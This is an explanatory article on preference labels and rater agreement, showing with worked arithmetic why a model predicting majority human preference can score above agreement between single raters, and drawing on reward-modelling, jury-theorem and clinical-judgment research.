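# Predicting what most raters prefer: why models can score above the agreement between single raters

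## What preference labels record and what agreement between raters measures

AI developers gather human judgements by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints one such pair from a public dataset, for the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The 356-word answer goes through factors such as style, while the 53-word answer says that the choice depends on the person. Suppose that, of five people who read both, four choose the long answer and one chooses the short one.

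These five people are raters, and their choices are preference labels. When researchers claim that a model judges better than people do, they have often compared its choices with such labels, so it matters what the labels record. The lone vote for the short answer could be a mistake, or it could come from someone who likes short answers, and we can't tell which from the 4–1 tally.

### How developers collect and use the labels

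Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that developers collect people's choices between answers because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. The forms that raters fill in vary. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude that forces raters to pick a side. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, three to five raters instead score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues infer the preference from the difference between two answers' scores. Developers also write instructions on what raters should weigh, but outsiders seldom see them.

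Most developers then reduce each comparison to a chosen answer and a rejected one. For example, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare pairs of long research reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided. The dataset recorded the question, the preferred report and the rejected report. This method would record the necklace vote the same way as a 5–0 vote.

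Developers can use these records to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of about 1.39 for A gives 80%, the share of the necklace vote that went to the long answer. Training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. The developer then trains a chatbot to write answers that score highly.

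Researchers also use the labels to evaluate LLM judges, which are language models prompted to do a rater's job. Before relying on a judge, they usually check how well its choices match human ones. Researchers use LLM judges mostly because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its consistency checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days.

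### Four sources of disagreement

Raters sometimes skim, click the wrong button or waver between two answers that seem equally good, and would choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten raters returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Each rater judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries, so differences between people cannot explain the changes. A rater who departed at random from their usual choice one time in five would also repeat 68% of their choices (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The sample is small, though, and Lambert points out that preferences can drift, so some of the 24 changes may be real changes of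 mind.

Raters also disagree when a task is ambiguous. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other acts as the server and prints a command line. Both are fair readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues attributed 20% of the disagreements they studied in the MultiPref dataset, and 22% of those in HelpSteer2, to underspecified prompts.

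Raters also disagree because of lasting differences in taste or values. The dissenter in the necklace vote may prefer short answers and would pick the short one every time. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 (a disagreement can have several causes). Raters also differed over formatting and over whether a model should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than error. That may well be right for the pairs they studied, but they left out pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, which had the most reversals in the repeat test. They also assigned the causes themselves, by reading the answers. Checking whether dissenters stick to their own opinion is a more direct test, and Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use that kind of consistency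 in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* to separate stable opinions from noise.

Pooled labels easily hide such differences. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of coffee temperature. If two raters have strong and opposite tastes, and the dataset does not record who gave which label, many comparisons come out near fifty-fifty, as they would if neither rater cared.

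Finally, raters may not know enough. A HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a certain group in number theory, and one answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A mathematician would reject it, but someone else might like the confident explanation. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* argues that because of such knowledge gaps, labels can differ from raters' true preferences. Ignorance doesn't always cause disagreement. If none of the five raters knows what the sieve does, the wrong answer can win 5–0, and adding more raters with the same gap does not remove this shared error.

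*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation, which is the most important distinction for predicting labels. A model can in principle learn systematic variation, such as a certain rater's preference for short answers or a kind of mistake that fools people without mathematical training. It cannot learn random variation, such as when a rater will click the wrong option by accident.

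### Pairwise agreement, kappa and alpha

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same label to the same item. In the necklace vote, the five raters form ten pairs. The four who chose the long answer form six pairs that agree, and the dissenter forms a disagreeing pair with each of them. Pairwise agreement on this item is therefore 60%, although 80% of the raters chose the same answer. Researchers average this figure over all items, and *DMoERM* (2024) gives a usual range of 60 to 75% for preference data.

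Raters would agree on some items even if they chose without reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement between two raters and c is the agreement expected by chance, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

The same 70% agreement between two raters can mean moderate agreement beyond chance or almost none, depending on how often each rater picks the first answer. If they agree on 70 of 100 comparisons and each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If each picks the first answer 80% of the time and they still agree on 70, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa drops to (0.7 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

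Published figures show the same pattern. Lv and colleagues report pairwise agreement of 71.4% and a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.428, the value the formula gives when chance agreement is 50%. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three raters chose between two labels for each item. Pairwise agreement was 89%, and all three raters agreed on 84% of items, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25 because one label was so common that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 85%.

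Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the first pair of raters above, it is 1 − 0.3 / 0.5, or about 0.4. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, attributes alpha's popularity to its flexibility. It works for any number of raters, handles missing labels, and can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

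All of these numbers measure reproducibility, meaning how far another rater with the same instructions would give the same labels. They do not measure correctness, so five raters who are all misled by the sieve still have perfect agreement. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, list the conditions Krippendorff set for reading alpha as reliability, including that raters are interchangeable and that nobody knows the correct answers. They add that agreement measures are not designed to detect systematic errors.

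The agreement rate also depends on how the rating is organised. *DMoERM* randomly divided 200 pairs of answers into two groups. For one group, raters chose the better answer directly; for the other, they first scored the answers on five qualities, such as readability and logic. Raters agreed on the overall preference more often for the pairs they had scored first. Data cleaning can also raise agreement. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out items with high disagreement. A claim that "humans agree 70% of the time" on some task therefore describes a particular group of raters, rating form and selection of items.

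### Three things a model could predict

A model that is supposed to "predict human preference" could be predicting any of three things.

The individual target is the label that one rater gives, either a particular person or someone drawn at random. For a random rater from the necklace panel, the best guess is the long answer, which is wrong whenever that rater is the dissenter.

The majority target is the label that most raters give. In the example this is again the long answer, but now the guess is right, and the dissenter's vote doesn't lower the model's score. The majority of a small panel can differ from the majority of all possible raters. If 60% of all possible raters preferred the long answer, about 32% of random five-rater panels would still vote for the short one.

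The latent target is something unobserved that supposedly lies behind the labels, such as a true answer or a shared scale of quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as agreement with a "ground truth reward" in ranking pairs of outputs. The number theory prompt plainly has a true answer. For the necklace, it is much less clear that one answer is better for everybody, and Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice of minimising variation in labels assumes a ground truth. The dissenter may have misjudged if there is a shared scale, but otherwise he has correctly reported what he likes.

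The choice of target can change a model's score a great deal even when its output stays the same. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four human raters and an LLM judge graded 168 images. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, pairs of human raters averaged 0.531. The judge scored between 0.532 and 0.581 against individual raters, so it looks like one more rater. Against the majority of the four, it scored 0.729, higher than any pair of humans. But the human raters were compared with individuals rather than with a majority, so the gap between 0.729 and 0.531 reflects both the change of target and any difference between the judge and the raters.

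### The claim that agreement is a limit

Even when two raters agree only 70% of the time, a model can predict what most raters prefer more than 70% of the time. The 70% can look like a limit because, when raters disagree, there seems to be no right answer for the model to predict.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six explicit statements from language processing research of the idea that agreement between raters limits how well a machine can score. Neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. They found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored above the agreement between raters. The median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75. Because they went looking for such cases, their count can't be used to estimate how common these cases are. Most of the scores were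 F1, which balances missed items against false alarms and matches kappa only where chance agreement is close to zero.

The claim that agreement between raters sets a ceiling on model performance persisted. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found it in later papers, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors, and built simulations in which a model scores above the agreement between raters. They also describe a group of researchers who decided in 2015 that models had reached this ceiling on the existing tests of word similarity. The group collected a new set of human ratings, which may have been less necessary than they thought.

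Researchers still disagree in 2026 about whether human agreement limits how well a model can score. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a paper on judging speech, reports human agreement for context and "not as a strict upper bound". *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) takes an intermediate position. It uses the average match between a single rater and the pooled ratings as the bound, but warns that a model may exceed it because the bound is only an estimate. A model could also exceed such a bound by making fewer slips than a single rater.

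Lv and colleagues found that one expert matched another 71.4% of the time. They test their models against majority votes of three or more experts, so the supposed limit of 71.4% was measured against a different target from the models' scores.

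## How the highest attainable score depends on what is predicted

If 80% of all possible raters prefer answer A on an item, a model that always answers A will match a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time and the majority every time. Two randomly chosen raters agree only 68% of the time, because they both choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This is lower than the model's 80% because either rater may be in the minority, while the model always gives the majority's answer.

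The necklace panel also split 80–20. Its pairwise agreement was lower, at 60%, only because each pair had to be two different people from the panel of five.

### The ceiling for predicting one rater

Let p be the share of raters who prefer answer A on an item. Two random raters agree on that item with probability p² + (1 − p)². The pairwise agreement, G, is the average of this probability over all items, written E[p² + (1 − p)²].

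The best guess about a random rater's choice is the more popular answer, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer answer A. The highest attainable score for predicting individual choices is therefore E[max(p, 1 − p)], the average over all comparisons. This limit applies to a model that doesn't know who the rater is. Suppose 20% of raters prefer B, and they are the same people every time, such as those who always like the shorter answer. A model that knew each rater's past choices could then score above 80% and might in principle reach 100%.

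G limits this ceiling to a range but does not determine it exactly. If m is the larger of p and 1 − p, the ceiling is the average of m over items, and agreement on an item is m² + (1 − m)². Since 1 − m is never larger than m, this agreement is at most m² + m(1 − m) = m, so the ceiling is at least G. For the upper limit, agreement on an item also equals (1 + (2m − 1)²) / 2, so 2G − 1 is the average of (2m − 1)² over items. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average of 2m − 1 is at most √(2G − 1), and the ceiling is at most (1 + √(2G − 1)) / 2.

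With G at 68%, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, and the ceiling lies between 68% and 80%. Both ends are possible:

- If every item splits 80–20, agreement is 68% and the ceiling is 80%.
- If raters are unanimous on 36% of items and evenly split on the rest, agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%. The ceiling is also 68%, because on the evenly split items there is no more popular answer to guess.

Three labels per item would not distinguish these two datasets, because in both of them three raters would vote 3–0 on 52% of items and 2–1 on the other 48%. With five labels per item, the datasets would differ, with 4–1 votes on about 42% of items in the first and 20% in the second.

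Experts agreed 71.4% of the time on the research reports that Lv and colleagues studied, so the formula gives a ceiling between 71.4% and 82.7% for predicting one expert. The 71.4% that they call a "practical upper bound" is therefore the lowest value the ceiling could have, even when the target is one expert's judgment rather than the majority's.

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 203 travel experts to compare pairs of itineraries, with three experts for each pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time. To estimate the human ceiling, Qu and colleagues assumed three possible labels and the same error rate on every item. If an expert gives the correct label with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, two experts agree with probability r² + (1 − r)² / 2. This equals 0.717 when r is 0.839, so they put the ceiling at about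 83.9%. Equal error rates give the highest ceiling that this level of agreement allows. If the experts were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided between two labels on the others, the ceiling would be 71.69%.

### The ceiling for predicting a majority

Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of being right on each item, independently of the other raters. "Right" can mean that the rater gave the correct answer or just that they chose the more popular one, because the arithmetic is the same.

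The majority of a three-rater panel is right when all three raters are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6% of the time. A fourth rater, whose vote does not count towards this held-out majority, matches it when the rater and the majority are both right or both wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or 73.8%. A perfect predictor, which always gives the answer that 80% of raters choose, matches the majority 89.6% of the time. It fails to match when at least two of the three raters chose the less popular answer.

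| Votes in the panel | One further rater matches the majority | A perfect predictor matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 78.8% | 98.0% |
| All possible raters | 80.0% | 100.0% |

A model that is as accurate as one rater, right 80% of the time with independent errors, scores 73.8% against the majority of three. Comparing this with the 68% agreement between two raters makes the model look almost six points better than people, although a fourth rater would also score 73.8%. Even a model that is less accurate than the raters can score above 68%. If it is right only 73% of the time, it matches the majority of three with probability 0.73 × 0.896 + 0.27 × 0.104, or 68.2%.

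None of this happens in the dataset where raters are unanimous on 36% of items and evenly split on the rest. There, a fourth rater and a perfect predictor both match the majority vote of three raters 68% of the time. So if a model reliably scores above pairwise agreement on a majority target, the dataset must contain items on which most, but not all, raters prefer the same option.

The size of the panel also matters when researchers correct a score for errors in the labels. Qu and colleagues' scoring formula matched the experts' majority votes on 60.29% of pairs, which they converted into an estimated 68.9% agreement with the true preference. The conversion uses the error rate of a single expert, although each label was the majority vote of three. Under their assumptions, such a majority would be correct about 93% of the time, compared with 83.9% for one expert. The labels therefore contained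 less error than the conversion allowed for, and 68.9% is probably too high.

### Learning the majority from single labels

Many preference datasets have only one label for each comparison, so a model trained on them is never given a majority vote. Whether it learns to answer like a typical rater, mistakes included, depends on what the training rewards.

The usual training objective is log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model outputs a probability q that the rater will choose A, its loss is −log q when the rater chooses A and −log(1 − q) when the rater chooses B. Over many items for which the same share p of raters prefer A, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). The slope of this expression with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p, so the average loss is lowest when the model outputs the share of raters who prefer A. When p is 0.8, for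 example, the average loss is 0.50 for an output of 80%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.93 for 99%.

The developer turns this share into a choice by picking A whenever q is above one half, which is the majority's choice. A model that instead chose A at random 80% of the time would match a rater only 68% of the time, the same rate as another rater. The gain comes from always choosing the likelier option. Language models also almost always do this when developers sample from them at low temperature.

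The model needs enough similar items to learn from. It can't estimate p from one vote on one pair of answers, but it can learn from thousands of pairs how much raters care about length or accuracy, because errors that differ between raters largely cancel out. The model reduces noise by averaging across items, whereas a panel does so by averaging across people.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, formalise the idea by treating each label as an unbiased draw from the population. A rater who must choose between A and B will choose A with probability p, so the average label is p, even though no rater knows p. They prove that graded labels, such as "slightly better", give the same expected log loss as single choices if they also average out to p. With unlimited data, it therefore makes no difference which kind the developer collects. With limited data,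 graded labels are less noisy, and Liu and colleagues' reward models were more accurate when trained on them. However, graded labels may not average out to p, because one person's "slightly better" may be another's "better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer, but this asks each rater to estimate p instead of saying which answer they like.

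Richie and colleagues simulated two raters who labelled separate halves of 1,000 training items, so each item had only one label. Each rater chose label 1 with a probability that rose smoothly with a single feature of the item. A simple statistical model trained on these labels predicted both raters' labels on 100 new items. Averaged over 100 runs, the model's kappa with the raters was about 0.35, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.16. The two labels were equally common, so these values correspond to agreement of about 67.5% and 58%. When raters agree 58% of the time, the formula above puts the ceiling between 58% and 70%, and the model came close to the upper end.

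Richie and colleagues then made the task harder by giving the two raters different thresholds for choosing label 1. This increased the model's lead over the raters' agreement, because the model learned a compromise between the thresholds that was closer to each rater than they were to each other. They also hid from the model a second feature that the raters were using, which reduced the model's lead and sometimes reversed it. The model still beat the agreement between raters in 26 of 27 combinations of settings when it always gave the likelier label, and in 20 of 27 when it drew its labels at random from its predicted probabilities. Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that both outcomes would occur, so these counts don't indicate how often real models will exceed agreement. But the results show that a model must capture most of what raters respond to before averaging out their errors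 can help. Models of language long failed to capture that much, which may be one reason why agreement looked like a limit.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared error

In the table above, the majority is right more often when the panel is larger. This is an instance of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and relies on assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability of being right, and one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. If that probability is above one half, adding voters raises the chance that the majority is right, and the chance approaches 100% as the panel grows. If it is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be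 right.

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this its main metaphysical assumption. The assumption holds for the number theory prompt but perhaps not for the necklace one, where a vote by thousands of people might show only which answer is more popular.

Even where a correct answer exists, raters' errors are rarely independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth to be the last common influence on the votes. Jurors usually see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, many of them will make the same mistake. Raters likewise all read the same two answers. Adding raters measures people's reactions to those answers more precisely but adds no new evidence about which one is correct.

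In a working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are in tension. To illustrate, suppose the confident but wrong answer about the sieve fools 80% of raters. Errors are then correlated across the whole dataset, because this item makes many raters wrong at once. Within this item, errors are independent, since each rater either sees through the answer or doesn't. But each rater has only a 20% chance of being right, so the competence assumption fails.

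Mistakes that most raters share limit how often a perfect predictor of the majority can be correct. Suppose that 80% of raters choose the correct answer on nine items out of ten, while on the tenth a common mistake leads 80% of them to the wrong one. Every item splits 80–20, so two raters agree 68% of the time. A predictor that always matches the majority of all possible raters scores 100% on the majority target, but its answers are correct only 90% of the time. An expert who is always correct would score 90% on the same target.

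The predictor is still correct more often than a single rater, who is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. Nobody can tell from the votes alone that 10% of the majorities are wrong, because the labels look the same as they would without any shared error. Agreement sets an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy, since two raters who are both right must agree, but high agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses a square-root version of this upper limit to help test claims that models outperform people.

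*Odds Law* (2026) states that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If correlation between voters never pushes their chance of being right below 50%, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. *Odds Law* measures the slowdown with an effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the actual number and γ is the correlation between two voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters produce about as steady a result as ten independent ones.

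Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, and concluded that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The formula gives the same figure: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a calculation based on Condorcet's theorem predicted about 94%. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges who were each right about 68% of the time, as these were, would almost never be unanimously wrong.

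These figures come from language models, which often have similar training, so they can't be applied to human raters. Human raters also share an education, a set of instructions and a text that may be misleading, but measuring how much their errors overlap would require correct answers from a source other than the raters.

### One scale of quality or several

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the latent target is a single scale of quality. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets out a simple account of how people choose that leads to the model's formula. A rater has a fixed utility for each answer, a number for how much they value it. When the rater chooses, a random disturbance shifts each utility up or down, and the rater picks the answer with the higher result. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve,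 the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of choosing each answer, with utilities in place of scores.

Suppose that all raters have the same utilities, and that answer A's utility is 1.39 higher than the other answer's. Then 80% of choices go to A, and the other 20% are slips. Whatever the size of the gap, the more popular answer has the higher utility, so a model that predicts the majority of all possible raters also ranks the answers correctly by latent utility. In this case, the running example describes real denoising, because the model recovers what every rater would choose without the disturbances.

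An 80–20 split can also arise when no rater makes a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and would rather see something else, while the other 20% need the information to know whether they can afford college. The vote is then 80–20 against showing it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives a gap of 1.39 between the options, which need not match any user's preferences. If the information lowers each high-income user's utility by one unit and raises each low-income user's by twenty, showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. The majority has therefore voted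 against the option with the higher average utility, and a model that predicts its vote perfectly has not corrected anyone's mistake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the users' income hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but does not reach the model. In most preference datasets, hidden context includes the rater's identity, passing moods and differences in how raters read the instructions. The researchers prove that a reward model can still recover the order of average utilities if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition fails for the Pell Grant, where the variation between users is much larger for one option than for the other. They also prove that no method can recover average utilities in every case from comparisons alone, no matter how many, because each comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how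 strongly.

With three or more answers, a reward model may not predict the majority preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard training method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative. If three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its Borda count is 60%. B gets 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, which is wrong when the target is the majority preference.

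The finding that log loss is lowest when the model reports p assumes that the model can state any probability for any pair of answers. A reward model gives each answer one score and derives all its probabilities from the differences between scores, so it cannot express every combination of probabilities. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of choices favour the first answer over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. This can happen when three groups of equal size have different rankings. No set of scores can reproduce the pattern, because any ranking of the answers contradicts at least one majority. A model that judges each pair separately could predict all three majorities, while a reward model can predict at most two. On the individual target, the pairwise model's ceiling is 66.7%. The reward model's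 is 5/9, or 55.6%, which is also the agreement between two random raters.

Dong and colleagues split the gap between a reward model's log loss and the lowest attainable loss into two parts. One part arises when the model treats different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The other arises from cycles like the one above and tends to grow with more detail, because the model then distinguishes more answers that no single scale can rank. In their experiments with synthetic and real preference data, the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. So on data from people who disagree, a more capable standard reward model does not necessarily come closer to the lowest attainable loss.

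Hidden context also affects accuracy when raters follow different instructions. One Anthropic dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons matched raters' helpfulness choices 72.6% of the time, while one trained on both kinds matched them 68.2% of the time. Both were tested on the same helpfulness labels, so the drop comes from what the models learned. As a remedy, the researchers had models predict a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version of this method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that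 a single score is combining several different standards.

### Ratings on a scale

When raters give scores, for example from 1 to 5, researchers often measure agreement by correlation. The choice of target matters here as well. Suppose that any two raters' scores correlate at r, and put all scores on a common scale with a variance of 1. The covariance between one rater and the mean of k others is then r. The variance of that mean is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, which gets smaller as more raters join because their individual deviations partly cancel. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between one rater and the mean of k others:

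r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

If two raters correlate at 0.40, one rater correlates with the mean of 16 others at 0.40 / √(7/16), or about 0.60. A model that reaches 0.60 against the mean of 16 has done only as well as one typical rater, even though 0.60 is well above the 0.40 between single raters. A model that predicted the average score of all possible raters would reach the highest attainable correlations, about 0.96 with the mean of 16 and √0.40, or about 0.63, with a single rater.

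The formula can also adjust for panel size when a model and a person are compared with panels of different sizes. Suppose that each of four raters correlates at 0.62 with the mean of the other three, while an LLM judge correlates at 0.70 with the mean of all four. The judge has a slight advantage because a mean of four ratings is less noisy than a mean of three. By the formula, any two of these raters correlate at about 0.51, and a fifth rater like them would correlate at about 0.64 with the mean of the four. The larger panel therefore accounts for about 0.02 of the judge's 0.08 lead, and only the remaining 0.06 could be evidence that the judge predicts the average rating better than a single person does.

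## Clinicians and chess players outperformed by models of their own choices

To test whether a model is right more often than the people it learned from, researchers need an external criterion, which is a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on those people. Clinical diagnosis and chess both have one. In each field, researchers built models from people's choices alone and checked them against patients' diagnoses or game results.

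### A model of each clinician

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. About half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

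In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) modeled each clinician by fitting a linear regression to predict that clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. The regression gives each score a weight, and the model rates a patient by adding up the weighted scores. Goldberg did not use the diagnoses to fit the weights, so the models' only information about psychosis came from the clinicians' ratings.

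He then measured validity, the correlation between a set of ratings and the actual diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Validity |
|---|---|
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Average model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Model of the pooled panel | 0.33 |
| Pooled panel (mean of all 29 clinicians) | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
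| Formula based on diagnoses | 0.44 |

Of the 29 models, 25 had a higher validity than the clinician they imitated. The gains were small, at most 0.07, but no model's validity was more than about 0.01 below its clinician's. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients' profiles and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed their clinicians in 72% of comparisons.

The diagnoses may not all have been independent of the test. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", which in studies like this usually means that whoever made the diagnosis had not relied on the test. The evidence for the models is weakest in these three samples. The average model was ahead of the average clinician by 0.02 among 77 patients and by 0.10 among 42, but behind by 0.07 among 181.

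### What the model gains and loses

A clinician who sees the same profile on two days may rate it differently because of boredom, fatigue or distraction. The model applies the clinician's own weights the same way every time. If the clinician's inconsistency is random, removing it should bring the ratings closer to the diagnoses. But a linear model also drops any useful rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as treating a high score on one scale as alarming only when another score is low.

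Goldberg used an equation from earlier research, the lens model equation, to separate these effects:

clinician's validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- G is the correlation between the ratings of the clinician's model and those of the best linear model of the diagnosis.
- Rₑ is the correlation between that best linear model and the diagnosis.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's model and the clinician's own ratings.
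- C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnosis and of the clinician's ratings that the two linear models leave unexplained. It is positive when the clinician has useful insights that a weighted sum misses.

The validity of the clinician's model is G × Rₑ. For the average clinician, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which gives 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so the clinician's own use of the same weights had a validity of 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. C was 0.08, and the second half of the equation adds about 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the actual 0.28 because these figures are rounded averages. Replacing a clinician with a model therefore added about 0.07 to validity through consistency and removed about 0.05 that came from useful non-linear judgment.

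A model of the pooled panel, however, was slightly less accurate than the panel itself. The panel's Rₛ was already 0.89, because averaging 29 ratings had removed most of the random variation. The model therefore gained only about 0.04, while it lost about 0.05.

The calculation treats everything that lowers Rₛ as inconsistency, except the useful part that C captures. But a clinician who consistently followed a complicated, worthless rule would also have a low Rₛ. Only repeated ratings of the same profiles could distinguish such a rule from random variation.

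Pooling the clinicians' judgments raised validity by 0.07 over the average clinician, compared with 0.03 for modelling each clinician. A model of one clinician removes that person's inconsistency but keeps their idiosyncratic weights, such as relying too much on one scale. A panel averages out both, but it takes much more work because every clinician has to rate every patient.

### Random weights and equal weights

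Goldberg's explanation suggests that clinicians have good weights but apply them unreliably. If so, a model with the clinician's weights should beat an equally consistent model with arbitrary ones. Dawes argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that even linear models with random weights were better than human judges. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he reports the comparison that he and his colleague Corrigan made on five datasets.

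They put all the input scores on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per dataset. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

| What people predicted | People | Models of people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
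| Students' grades, predicted in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

In Goldberg's data, the clinicians' weights scored only 0.01 higher than random ones. For the Oregon grade predictions and the faculty ratings, people's weights did clearly worse than random. They did noticeably better than random only for the ellipses, where people had learned a made-up scoring rule from feedback. Although that rule was not linear, a linear model of the people still outperformed the people themselves.

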